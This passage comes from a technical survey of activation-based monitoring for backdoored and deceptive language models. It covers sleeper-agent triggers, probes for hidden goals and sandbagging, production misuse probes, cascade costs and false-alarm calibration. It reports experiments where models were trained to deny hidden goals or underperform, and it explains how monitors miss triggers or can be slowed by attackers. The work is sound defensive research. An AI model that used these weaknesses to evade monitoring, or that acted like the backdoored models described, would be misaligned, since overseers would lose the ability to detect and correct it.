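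Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, left the trigger and the behaviour harder to separate. He planted a similar backdoor in a model with 360 million parameters, which wrote vulnerable database code for 2024 and safe code for 2023. He then compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder for splitting the activations into features. A crosscoder takes the activations of the original and fine-tuned models side by side. A differential autoencoder subtracts the original model's activations first and works only on the change:

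$$\Delta a = a_{\text{fine-tuned}} - a_{\text{original}}$$

Kumar tested both on 500 triggered prompts and 2,000 others, and counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. The best differential feature was active only on triggered prompts, so its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) was 100%. Its recall (the share of triggered prompts it caught) was 25%, the highest possible, because a feature could be active on only 125 prompts. The best crosscoder feature did almost no better than chance in most tests.

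The comparison supports subtracting the original model's activations, which removes most of what the two models have in common. It doesn't establish that an operator could find the backdoor this way, because Kumar picked the best feature from as many as 30,720 using trigger labels, which an operator wouldn't have. The feature may also be responding to the year, since every triggered prompt also contained "2024" and Kumar ran no test like Anthropic's, which put the trigger in an unrelated request.

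Activations can also react to text that resembles a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested an open reconstruction of the "DEPLOYMENT" sleeper agent. Its method ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious, although none of them set off the backdoor. This helps when searching for an unknown trigger, but a live monitor with the same sensitivity would flag a software engineer's question about deploying an application.

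Probes for deception have a similar weakness. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found that existing probes often raised false alarms on honest texts that contained sarcasm or recited false statements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes trained to distinguish honest instructions from deceptive ones did not consistently identify the answers in which a model lied.

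Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Telling FIBS* that a probe can use information that isn't in the text. They trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. Their most elaborate probe was a small transformer that read many tokens at six layers. They then took two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, in transcripts with the same structure. Only one of the models had the goal, and the probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995.

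In another of their experiments, a probe detected a hidden goal only while the goal was active, even though it remained in the model's weights. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to steer customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but only when the system prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer. With the enterprise prompt, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. When the prompt described a free-tier user, it flagged 2% of the model's denials at the same false-positive rate, which is no better than chance.

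### Transfer to a backdoor nobody has seen

The defection probe does not depend on a particular trigger, so in principle it should work on any backdoor that puts a model into a harmful state. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, withhold help until the user gave a password, print a fixed threat, give unsafe advice to people in certain countries, or misjudge the sentiment of a text.

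Mahmoud and colleagues built the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions like Anthropic's. Its AUROC averaged between 0.40 and 0.67 depending on the model, far below the original 0.99. Individual results ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. The lowest was for a password backdoor, where the trigger makes the model start helping, so a probe for danger could reasonably score the triggered prompts lower. The sentiment backdoors have no obvious connection with danger. The backdoors were also planted with a light form of fine-tuning, which may have affected the activations less than Anthropic's training did.

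Their own method is to look for features that different backdoors share. They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored copy, measured how much each sparse feature changed on average between the two, and kept the ten that changed most. They did this for three backdoors on Qwen3 8B, and five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

They then changed these features directly to see whether the backdoors depended on them. Suppressing one feature cut the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96%, although the researchers had not used that backdoor to choose the features. Amplifying another made the model misjudge 89% of texts that had no trigger. The researchers think the shared features switch the model into whatever behaviour the attacker chose.

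The approach worked less well as a detector. For each of the six models, the researchers trained a classifier on ten features from the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. The models' average AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, but these averages include the backdoor used for training and take the better of two classifiers for each model. Without the training backdoor, they range from 0.56 to 0.79. This is usually better than the defection probe, but too low for an automatic alarm.

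Two kinds of backdoor mostly fell outside the shared structure. When the researchers planted the sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly, the classifier's AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. The second kind, an "inductive" backdoor, comes from a general association in the training data. The model was trained on Israeli content with dates in 2027 and dishes from other countries with earlier dates, and then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared features hardly responded to this backdoor. The features that controlled the behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects.

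Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *SafetyNet*, tried to avoid the problem of transfer by training only on harmless inputs. Their system, Safety-Net, uses four anomaly detectors rather than a trained probe. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, and another uses the main directions of variation in the activations. The other two are autoencoders, which compress activations and then rebuild them. Because the autoencoders are trained only on normal activations, they should rebuild unusual ones badly. Safety-Net raises an alarm if any of the four detectors does.

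The reported accuracy of 96% is recall, the share of triggered prompts caught. On Llama 3 8B with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the four detectors together caught every triggered prompt using activations from one layer, but with an AUROC of only 0.66. The Mahalanobis detector alone also caught every one, with an AUROC of 0.89. The paper's figures appear to come from yes-or-no verdicts rather than continuous scores. If so, the combined system's recall of 100% and AUROC of 0.66 imply that it flagged about 68% of harmless prompts.

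Combining detectors helped when Chaudhary and Barez retrained the model to make triggered and harmless prompts look alike in its attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on the others. The simpler autoencoder's recall fell from 100% to 17%, but the Mahalanobis detector still caught every triggered prompt.

### Why success against misuse is weak evidence

AI companies already use probes in production to catch users who ask for dangerous help, and these probes can be very accurate. But developers train and test them to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and a harmless request can contain a backdoor's trigger. For example, the trigger could be the year 2024 in a programmer's request for a database function.

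A misuse probe might still react if the trigger put the model into the same internal state as a harmful request. If a trigger adds a vector $t$ to the activations, the score of a linear probe with direction $v$ changes by $v \cdot t$, so the effect depends on the direction of $t$ as well as its size. For example, adding (2, 5, −3) moves the activations a long way, but at right angles to the probe direction (3, 0, 2) from the earlier example, so the score changes by 6 + 0 − 6 = 0.

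*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model with a trigger that made it answer in French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal was at right angles to the direction that normally represents French. Language probes classified the text as English through the middle and later layers, even though the trigger's signal was already present and went on to cause the switch. A probe for harmful content could miss a harmful backdoor in the same way, but the paper did not test this. It studied language switching partly to avoid training a model to cause harm.

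Mahmoud and colleagues found that a classifier trained on harmful compliance carried over to some other backdoors, which suggests that the separation is not always complete. A developer could measure the overlap by planting several backdoors in a copy of the model and testing the misuse probe on harmless requests that contain the triggers. The result would apply only to backdoors similar to the planted ones.

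### Behaviour that nobody planted

Almost all of this evidence comes from behaviour that researchers trained into a model. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods they had not planted, using 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. On five of the six models, all four types of probe separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The researchers used another model to rate the answers and kept only those it rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which excluded the harder cases in between.

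The same probes detected AI agents pursuing a hidden side task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. However, the agents were following instructions to carry out the side task, and an agent that developed such a goal by itself might represent it differently.

Probes of this kind also depend on the model representing its statement as false. One of the eight models with planted goals had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose and deny it. The probe's AUROC on those denials was 0.63, and rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that, without the example, the model did not represent the denial as false. Across the eight models, simply comparing the probabilities each model assigned to an admission and a denial worked about as well as the probe, with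 a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

A model trained to justify harmful behaviour may give a probe even less to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports an experiment with a probe similar to Anthropic's. The probe flagged 96% of cases in a model trained simply to be hostile, but only 21% in one that had learned to present the same hostility as protective. That was lower than the 33% it flagged in the unmodified model.

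## The computing cost of reading activations on live traffic

A probe that looks for backdoors does the same kind of calculation as one that looks for malware requests. Its overhead depends on its size, how many layers and tokens it reads, and whether anyone has to wait for its score. Misuse probes in production are therefore good evidence of a backdoor monitor's overhead, though weak evidence of what it would catch. Their arithmetic adds almost no overhead, but moving activations, waiting for scores, storing data and extra hardware can add much more.

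### The arithmetic of the Iris Cyber Probe

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe the Iris Cyber Probe, which detects requests for help with cyberattacks and answers that provide it. They built it at the company Reflection AI for the language model Beam, which has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them on any one token. For every token, the probe does the following:

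1. It takes the 5,120 numbers that enter Beam's 27th layer.
2. It rescales them and compresses them into 64 features.
3. It uses the features to update a memory of 128 numbers, which it carries through the conversation.
4. It turns the memory into a score between 0 and 1.

The memory follows a simple rule, which applies to each of its numbers separately:

$$m_t = (1-z_t)\,m_{t-1} + z_t\,c_t$$

Here $c_t$ is new content computed from the token's features, and $z_t$, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old memory that $c_t$ replaces. With an old value of 0.8, new content of 0.2 and $z_t = 0.25$, the new value is 0.65. The score can therefore reflect something the user wrote thousands of tokens earlier without the probe processing that text again.

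Each weight in the probe needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so the main operations come to

$$2 \times (5{,}120 \times 64 + 2 \times 64 \times 128 + 128) = 688{,}384$$

By the same rule, Beam needs about 2 × 23 billion, or 46 billion, arithmetic operations. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and adds roughly 0.0015% to the model's arithmetic. Compressing the 5,120 numbers accounts for about 95% of that addition.

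Alfano and colleagues divided test conversations into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a much larger language model that read the text, detected 72.7%. With a 1% target, the probe detected 65.0% and Kimi K3 detected 27.7%. The probe had the advantage of training on about a million labelled chunks, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. On short, isolated requests, the language models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

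The researchers also replayed recorded attacks on Beam. Of the original attempts, 8.27% had succeeded, and 0.56% would have succeeded without triggering the probe. The attacker had never faced the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would detect someone trying to evade it. None of the tests involved a backdoor.

### One token in a shared server

At each step, a busy server collects tokens from many requests, stacks their vectors into one large table and runs the table through the model. Some rows belong to new prompts and others to answers in progress. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes inside such a server. The library's main difficulty is working out which request each row of activations belongs to.

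In this invented example, one step handles three requests. Request A has a 50-token prompt, and the server has already processed 57 of its tokens. Request B is new, and request C is a long way into its answer.

| Row | Request | Tokens already processed | Position of this token, counting from 0 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 57 | 57 | Answer |
| 1 | B | 0 | 0 | Prompt |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1 | Prompt |
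| 3 | B | 0 | 2 | Prompt |
| 4 | C | 912 | 912 | Answer |

If request A finishes, request C's next token may be in a different row. So at every step the library reads the server's schedule and counts through the rows to work out which request each token belongs to and its position in that request. An error in this matching could stop the wrong user's request.

The library also has to capture the right vectors. In some models, the serving software vLLM delays adding a layer's output to the residual stream, because combining that addition with the next layer's first operation is faster. A monitor that took the obvious vector would get only part of the layer's output, and the probe would still produce a score, but a meaningless one. Khatri checks for this by running the same small model in two systems and comparing the captured vectors.

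The monitor then copies the vector to wherever the probe runs. At two bytes per number, one of Beam's vectors takes about 10 kilobytes. The server can process up to 16,384 prompt tokens in one step, so the vectors from a single layer can take up to 168 megabytes. After scoring, the system either releases the token to the user or sends a command to stop the request.

Many servers save their work on text that requests have in common, such as a company's standard instructions. When that text comes up again, the server skips most of the calculation, so there are no new activations to read. A probe with a memory can avoid this problem by saving its memory at the same point, which for the Iris probe means only 128 numbers. A monitor without any saved state would miss the shared text unless the server processed it again.

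### The measured cost at 64 users

Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for large models. They simulated up to 64 simultaneous users and withheld each token until its score arrived. The probe ran either on one of the four GPUs or on a fifth one of its own. At 64 users, the results were as follows:

| | No probe | Probe on a shared GPU | Probe on a fifth GPU |
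|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Change in tokens produced per second | | −4.8% | −0.6% |
| Change in tokens per second per GPU | | −4.8% | about −20% |
| Median time to complete an answer | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

On the shared GPU, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Throughput fell by 4.8%, although the probe accounts for only about 0.0015% of the arithmetic.

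Part of the gap comes from overhead that hardly depends on the amount of arithmetic. A processor needs time to start each operation, fetch the data and pass on the result. Khatri timed two kinds of probe on a laptop. The first calculated the length of a vector, which took about 1,500 operations and 24 microseconds. The second, a small neural network, took about 394,000 operations and 160 microseconds, so it did 256 times as much arithmetic in less than seven times the time.

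Sharing a GPU probably adds to the loss. The four GPUs each hold part of every layer and must exchange results before continuing, so a delay on one delays the others. The simulated users also waited for the final score before sending another request, which left the server with less work. About 0.8 percentage points of the 4.8% loss came from a slightly longer measurement period. Alfano and colleagues did not measure how much each of the other causes contributed.

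The fifth GPU removed most of the throughput loss. The remaining 0.6% may be noise, because throughput in runs without the probe drifted by up to 1.4%. But an operator with a fixed number of GPUs would get more throughput by running the probe on the same GPUs as the model, since the fifth could then serve users too. Even at 100,000 tokens a second, the probe would need only about 69 billion operations a second, and a current data-centre GPU can do more than a quadrillion. One scoring GPU might therefore serve many copies of the model, although the researchers didn't test this.

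The server can work on one user's token while another's waits for a score, so users can wait longer even when the server produces as many tokens as before. With the fifth GPU, answers took 11% longer to complete, but throughput hardly changed.

### Inline and asynchronous monitoring

In inline monitoring, the output depends on the monitor's result. One form withholds each token until its score arrives. An asynchronous monitor scores a copy of the activations while the model keeps running. Undercurrent supports both, but only its inline probes can stop a request. Its asynchronous probes record results for someone to act on later.

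Khatri estimates the delay that inline probes add to each generated token as

$$\Delta \approx \sum_{e} m_e\,(t_c + t_{p,e})$$

where $m_e$ is the number of vectors that probe $e$ reads per token, $t_c$ is the time to copy a vector and $t_{p,e}$ is the time to score it. Eight of the small neural-network probes, each reading one layer, took 1.28 milliseconds per token. The model was GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, and it needed about 47 milliseconds per token on the laptop. The probes therefore added about 2.7%.

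That figure comes from timing the probes directly, because total throughput was too noisy to show the difference. Some runs with probes were faster than the run without any. Khatri has not measured the overhead on a GPU. A GPU produces tokens much faster, so a fixed delay would be a larger share of the time per token. If a token took 10 milliseconds and the probes still took 1.28, they would add 13%. The library's vLLM version also requires the operator to turn off a standard speed-up that replays pre-recorded sequences of GPU operations, because the replay skips the code that captures activations.

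An operator can limit how long an inline probe may take. If the probe misses the deadline, the system either lets the output through or stops the request. Letting the output through keeps the service running but gives an attacker a reason to slow the probe down. If the system stops the request instead, an overloaded monitor will interrupt harmless requests. On a shared server, waiting for one request's probe also delays every other request processed in the same step.

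With an asynchronous probe, the operator has to decide what happens when the probe can't keep up. Khatri tested a probe deliberately slowed to 100 milliseconds per vector, about twice as long as GPT-2 took to produce a token, with a queue that could hold four vectors.

| When the queue is full | Tokens per second | Vectors scored, out of 1,008 | Median time to the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the oldest vector | 20.6 | 479 | 2.67 s |
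| Discard the newest vector | 19.7 | 503 | 2.69 s |
| Make the model wait | 9.9 | 1,008 | 5.96 s |
| No probe | 21.3 | | 2.96 s |

The operator thus loses either half the data or half the speed. Losing data would especially hurt backdoor detection, because the discarded vectors may include those that react to the trigger. In a probe with a memory, such as Iris, the gap would also affect later scores.

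Even an inline probe can't always stop the model immediately. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so the model produces at least one more token after the one that triggered the alarm, and sometimes several under heavy load. Passing the probe's result between separate programs can add another step. The extra token may not matter in a long answer, but it would if the answer were a single word. An operator can hide it from the user by holding back the output, as Alfano and colleagues did, but this causes the longer waits they measured.

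### The Gemini probes

Google also uses probes to detect cyber misuse in its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the research behind them. Their preferred probe reads one layer halfway through the model and puts each token's vector through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units. From the result, it calculates a value $v_j$ and a weight $a_j$ for each token. It then takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest one:

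$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

The probe has ten sets of weights and values, called attention heads, which can respond to different features.

The short window prevents a long text from hiding a short attack. If ten consecutive tokens in a million-token prompt have a value of 5 and all the others have −1, the equally weighted average of the whole prompt is −0.99994, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, but the highest ten-token average is 5. In Google's tests, a simple probe that averaged over the whole text missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. The windowed probe missed 3% and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, even though the researchers had trained it only on short ones.

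Older attention probes take a weighted average of the whole text, which seems to require going back over it for every new token. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by keeping two running totals, one of the weighted values and one of the weights:

$$N_t = N_{t-1} + a_t v_t, \qquad D_t = D_{t-1} + a_t, \qquad \text{average} = N_t / D_t$$

The work per token then stays the same however long the conversation gets. Alfano and colleagues tested another attention probe whose work per token grows, because it compares each token with all the earlier ones. By their formula, it averages about 52 million operations per token over a conversation of 100,000 tokens, about 75 times as many as the Iris probe. It was no better than the Iris probe at locating harmful chunks.

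### Using a probe to decide what a second model reads

Monitoring all traffic with a second language model takes far more compute than monitoring it with a probe. The Gemini probes used less than one ten-thousandth as much compute as the language models that Google tested as monitors. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that its probes used six orders of magnitude less compute than medium-sized language models. The ratios differ partly because the probes and language models differed in size. Both ratios exclude the compute needed to produce the activations, which the main model produces anyway.

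Companies can combine the two in a cascade, in which a probe checks everything and a language model checks only some of it. If the probe costs $c_1$ per request, the language model costs $c_2$ and the probe passes on a fraction $f$ of requests, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f c_2$$

Google's cascade treats requests with low probe scores as harmless and those with high scores as harmful, and sends only those in between to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a weighted measure of missed attacks and false alarms, the probe alone had an error of 2.64% and Flash alone had 2.04%. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The paper gives both 8% and about 3% as the share of requests sent to Flash at the setting with the fewest errors.

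Anthropic's cascade detects attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025, Anthropic found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four systems in turn and paid people to look for jailbreaks against each one.

| System | Compute, relative to the first | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts |
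|---|---|---|
| One classifier for prompts, another for answers | 100% | 0.019 |
| One larger classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.009 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.009 |
| A probe, then a larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.005 |

The cascade formula explains the last step. In the third system, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of requests. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. In the fourth system, the probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of requests, for a total of 0.055, about an eighth as much. Most of the reduction therefore comes from using less compute in the first stage, because it checks every request. Part of the earlier drop from 150% to 27.8% came from newer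 classifier models and more efficient software.

These percentages compare monitoring systems with one another, not with the model being monitored. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If the first system in the table also added about 23%, the fourth would add about 0.8%.

Anthropic's probe reads every layer, unlike Google's. It joins the layers' vectors into one list and calculates a weighted sum. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, that takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Probes that used fewer layers missed more attacks. As the model generates text, the system keeps a moving average of the scores so that a single odd token doesn't raise an alarm. The average requires storing only one number per request.

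Training such a probe is awkward because each conversation has only one label, while the probe has to score every token, and a harmful conversation often begins harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores. The probe could then score the beginning of a harmful conversation as harmless without a large penalty, but a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation incurred a large one.

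When the probe forwards a request to the classifier, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). Combining them worked better than using either alone because they made different mistakes. In a month of tests on live traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. The low jailbreak rate in the table is less certain because it is based on one successful attempt out of about 198,000.

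The same design might work poorly against backdoors. Anthropic's second classifier checks for harmful text, so it could reject a probe's correct detection of a trigger if the output looked ordinary, as a wrong road-sign label would. A cascade for backdoors needs a second stage, such as functional attribution, that can recognise a hidden cause.

### Keeping the activations

Monitors can discard activations after scoring them, but an operator may want to keep them in order to investigate an incident or train a better probe. Assuming that a model like Beam has 60 layers, one token's activations at all of them take

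$$5{,}120 \times 60 \times 2 = 614{,}400 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 614 kilobytes.

| What the operator keeps | One 20,000-token session | One billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One score per token, at 4 bytes | 80 KB | 4 GB |
| One layer | 205 MB | 10 TB |
| All 60 layers | 12 GB | 614 TB |

The middle row is close to what people have found in practice. According to Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens of the model Kimi K2 Thinking took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. Writing the data fast enough can also be a problem, since a server producing 10,000 tokens a second would have to save about 6 gigabytes a second to keep every layer.

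Keeping the text and rerunning the model on it when someone needs the activations is usually cheaper than storing them. The rerun takes about as much computation as processing the text the first time, and the operator must still have exactly the same weights. Alfano and colleagues replayed one recorded conversation this way, and both probes they tried made the same decision on every chunk as before.

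Anthropic's researchers also recompute activations when they train their all-layer probes. Google's researchers save theirs to disk, which is practical because they use only one layer. Even so, Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts took 22 times as much computing as training on short ones. The long prompts could reach a million tokens, and their activations did not fit in the chips' memory, so the system spent much of its time moving data.

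### Which monitors are expensive

The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far activations are from normal, needs more arithmetic than a probe. It multiplies each vector of 5,120 numbers by a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, which takes about 52 million operations per vector. The matrix occupies about 105 megabytes per layer at four bytes per number. The table below compares the detector with other monitors on a model of Beam's size, again assuming 60 layers. The text monitors are language models that Alfano and colleagues tested, and their figures assume they read each token only once.

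| Monitor | Operations per token | Share of the model's own arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 10,240 | 0.00002% |
| Linear probe, all layers | 614,400 | 0.0013% |
| Iris Cyber Probe | 688,384 | 0.0015% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 52 million | 0.11% |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 3.1 billion | 7% |
| Text monitor, GLM-5.3 Flash | 36 billion | 78% |
| Text monitor, Kimi K3 | 208 billion | 450% |
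| Running the model 1,000 more times | 46 trillion | 100,000% |

These figures count only arithmetic, and the measurements on Beam show that a small probe's actual overhead can be thousands of times its share of the arithmetic. For the monitors at the bottom of the table, the arithmetic is the main source of overhead. An operator can also greatly reduce the computation by scoring fewer tokens. Anthropic's defection probe for sleeper agents reads only the last token of the prompt, and even an all-layer Mahalanobis detector would add little computation if it did the same.

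Most operators therefore have enough computing capacity to run a probe on every token, or a Mahalanobis detector on a few layers. A large text monitor is practical mainly as the second stage of a cascade. Repeated runs take too much computation even for that, unless the first stage passes on very few requests. If a probe passed on 5.5% of requests, as Anthropic's does, and the second stage ran the model 1,000 times on each of them, total computation would rise 56-fold. To limit the increase to 10%, the probe could pass on no more than one request in 10,000.

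## False alarms and the cost of acting on them

A first-stage probe that sends only one request in 10,000 to the next stage needs a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. Researchers more often test detectors at rates of 1% or 5%. When attacks are rare, those rates produce far more false alarms than true ones.

### One real alarm in a thousand

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, and 10 of them contain a trigger. Its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On an average day it flags 9.5 triggered requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one alarm in a thousand is real. The table compares this with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, assuming a person spends three minutes on each alarm.

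| | 1% false-positive rate | 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms per day | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alarms per day | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.09% | 8.7% |
| Review time per day | 500 hours | 5.5 hours |

If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are attacks, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

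$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half the alarms to be real, $f$ must be about $\pi r$, which here is one in 105,000. Axelsson (1999) got a similar figure, about one in 100,000, for systems that detect computer break-ins, and argued that false alarms are the limiting factor in their performance.

Raising the threshold enough to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would also make the monitor miss many more triggered requests. If the scores of harmless and triggered requests follow normal distributions with equal spread, recall would drop from 95% to about 60%, even for an excellent monitor with an AUROC of about 0.998.

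Published tests can hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors, which reads an agent's tool calls rather than its activations, had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every real one. If 0.1% were, only one alarm in 250 would be real.

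Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. At the 2% attack rate, the detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. A false-positive rate measured on easy examples may therefore be much too low.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Low precision is tolerable if a false alarm costs little and a missed attack costs a lot. Let $F$ be the cost of acting on a false alarm and $M$ the harm that acting on a real one prevents. Acting pays on average if the precision is above

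$$\frac{F}{F+M}$$

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) uses costs of $0.42 for a false alarm and $50 for a missed error in a hypothetical customer-service system, which gives a minimum precision of 0.8%. At these costs, the service with a million requests would spend $4,200 a day on false alarms to prevent $475 of harm. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would spend $42 to prevent the same harm. If each attack did $10,000 of damage, monitoring would be worth the cost even at the higher rate. However, $0.42 covers only 50 seconds of work by a reviewer paid $30 an hour.

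The minimum also depends on what the operator does about an alarm. A false alarm that only adds a line to a log does little harm, while one that stops a request annoys a customer. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) measured the effect of inserting a warning into a model's reasoning when a monitor suspects a mistake. The warnings sometimes disrupted correct reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B to benefit, at least 56% of the alarms had to be right, but another model could benefit even when fewer than 30% were right.

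An operator can also save effort by monitoring only the riskiest actions, such as large bank transfers, if attacks make up a larger share of them. In an example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 8.3% when one interaction in a thousand is an attack, and 47.6% when one in a hundred is. Selective monitoring works for a backdoor only if the operator can guess which actions the attacker is after.

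### Setting a threshold with harmless data

To set a threshold, an operator scores harmless requests that were not used to build the monitor. With 10,000 requests and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the operator sets the threshold so that 100 of them score above it. With a target of 0.01%, only one would score above it, so the threshold would depend almost entirely on one or two unusual requests.

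Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates the smallest number of examples that can support a given target. Suppose the operator puts the threshold at the highest of $m$ harmless scores. It is too low only if all $m$ requests happened to score below the level that a share $\alpha$ of harmless traffic exceeds, and the chance of that is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident of meeting the target, the operator needs this chance to be at most 5%:

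| Target false-positive rate | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The examples have to be independent, so a thousand messages from one customer don't count as a thousand examples. These numbers are also minimums, because a threshold set at the highest harmless score may miss many attacks, and a larger collection allows a lower threshold.

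Some backdoor detectors use far fewer examples by assuming that scores follow a particular distribution. *DetectViT* (2026), a method for image models, sets its thresholds three standard deviations above the average score of 64 or 128 clean images. If the scores follow a bell curve, fewer than 0.15% of clean images should exceed a threshold. But 128 images are too few to check this, because even if none of them raised an alarm, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 2.3%.

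The calculation also holds only if live traffic resembles the harmless examples. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools their detector recognised, to simulate a move to unfamiliar tools, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% at the same threshold. In separate tests on new domains, such as medicine or coding, the rate was between 50% and 72%. Resetting the threshold with 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain reduced it to between 22% and 31%.

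### Many scores in one session

A monitor that scores every token or every step of a task has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of $n$ steps has a false-positive rate of $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% for a task of 10 steps and 64% for one of 20. Keeping that chance at 1% for an answer of 1,000 tokens would require a rate of about one in 100,000 per token. Scores within a session are usually correlated, so the true chance may be lower. If the operator doesn't know how they are correlated, the operator can say only that the chance lies between $p$ and $np$, where $p$ is the rate per step or token and $n$ is the number of steps or tokens.

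The usual remedy is to calibrate on whole sessions. The operator takes the most suspicious score from each harmless session and sets the threshold from those. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a rule of this kind. If $k$ of $n$ harmless sessions would raise an alarm at a given threshold, they accept it when

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the target. With 999 sessions and a target of 1%, up to 9 may raise an alarm. With fewer than 99 sessions, no threshold qualifies. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the target on average over possible collections of sessions, which is a weaker promise than Gao's 95% confidence. It held in their tests on mathematics problems and harmful conversations, which used scores from separate verifier models.

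A threshold set this way has to be higher than one set on single tokens, so the monitor catches fewer attacks. The number of sessions also matters more than the amount of text, because a million tokens from 50 sessions provide only 50 examples.

### Testing the alarm policy instead of the probe

Gao tested how thresholds fixed in advance perform on new cases. The most realistic test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email, and some tool results contain an attacker's instructions. The monitor read the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model just after the model had received such a result, and had to predict whether the agent would carry out the instructions.

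The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any attempt in which the agent behaved safely, and as a detection if it flagged any attempt in which the agent obeyed the attacker. Gao set the thresholds using 100 cases with safe attempts, then tested them on cases with different user tasks.

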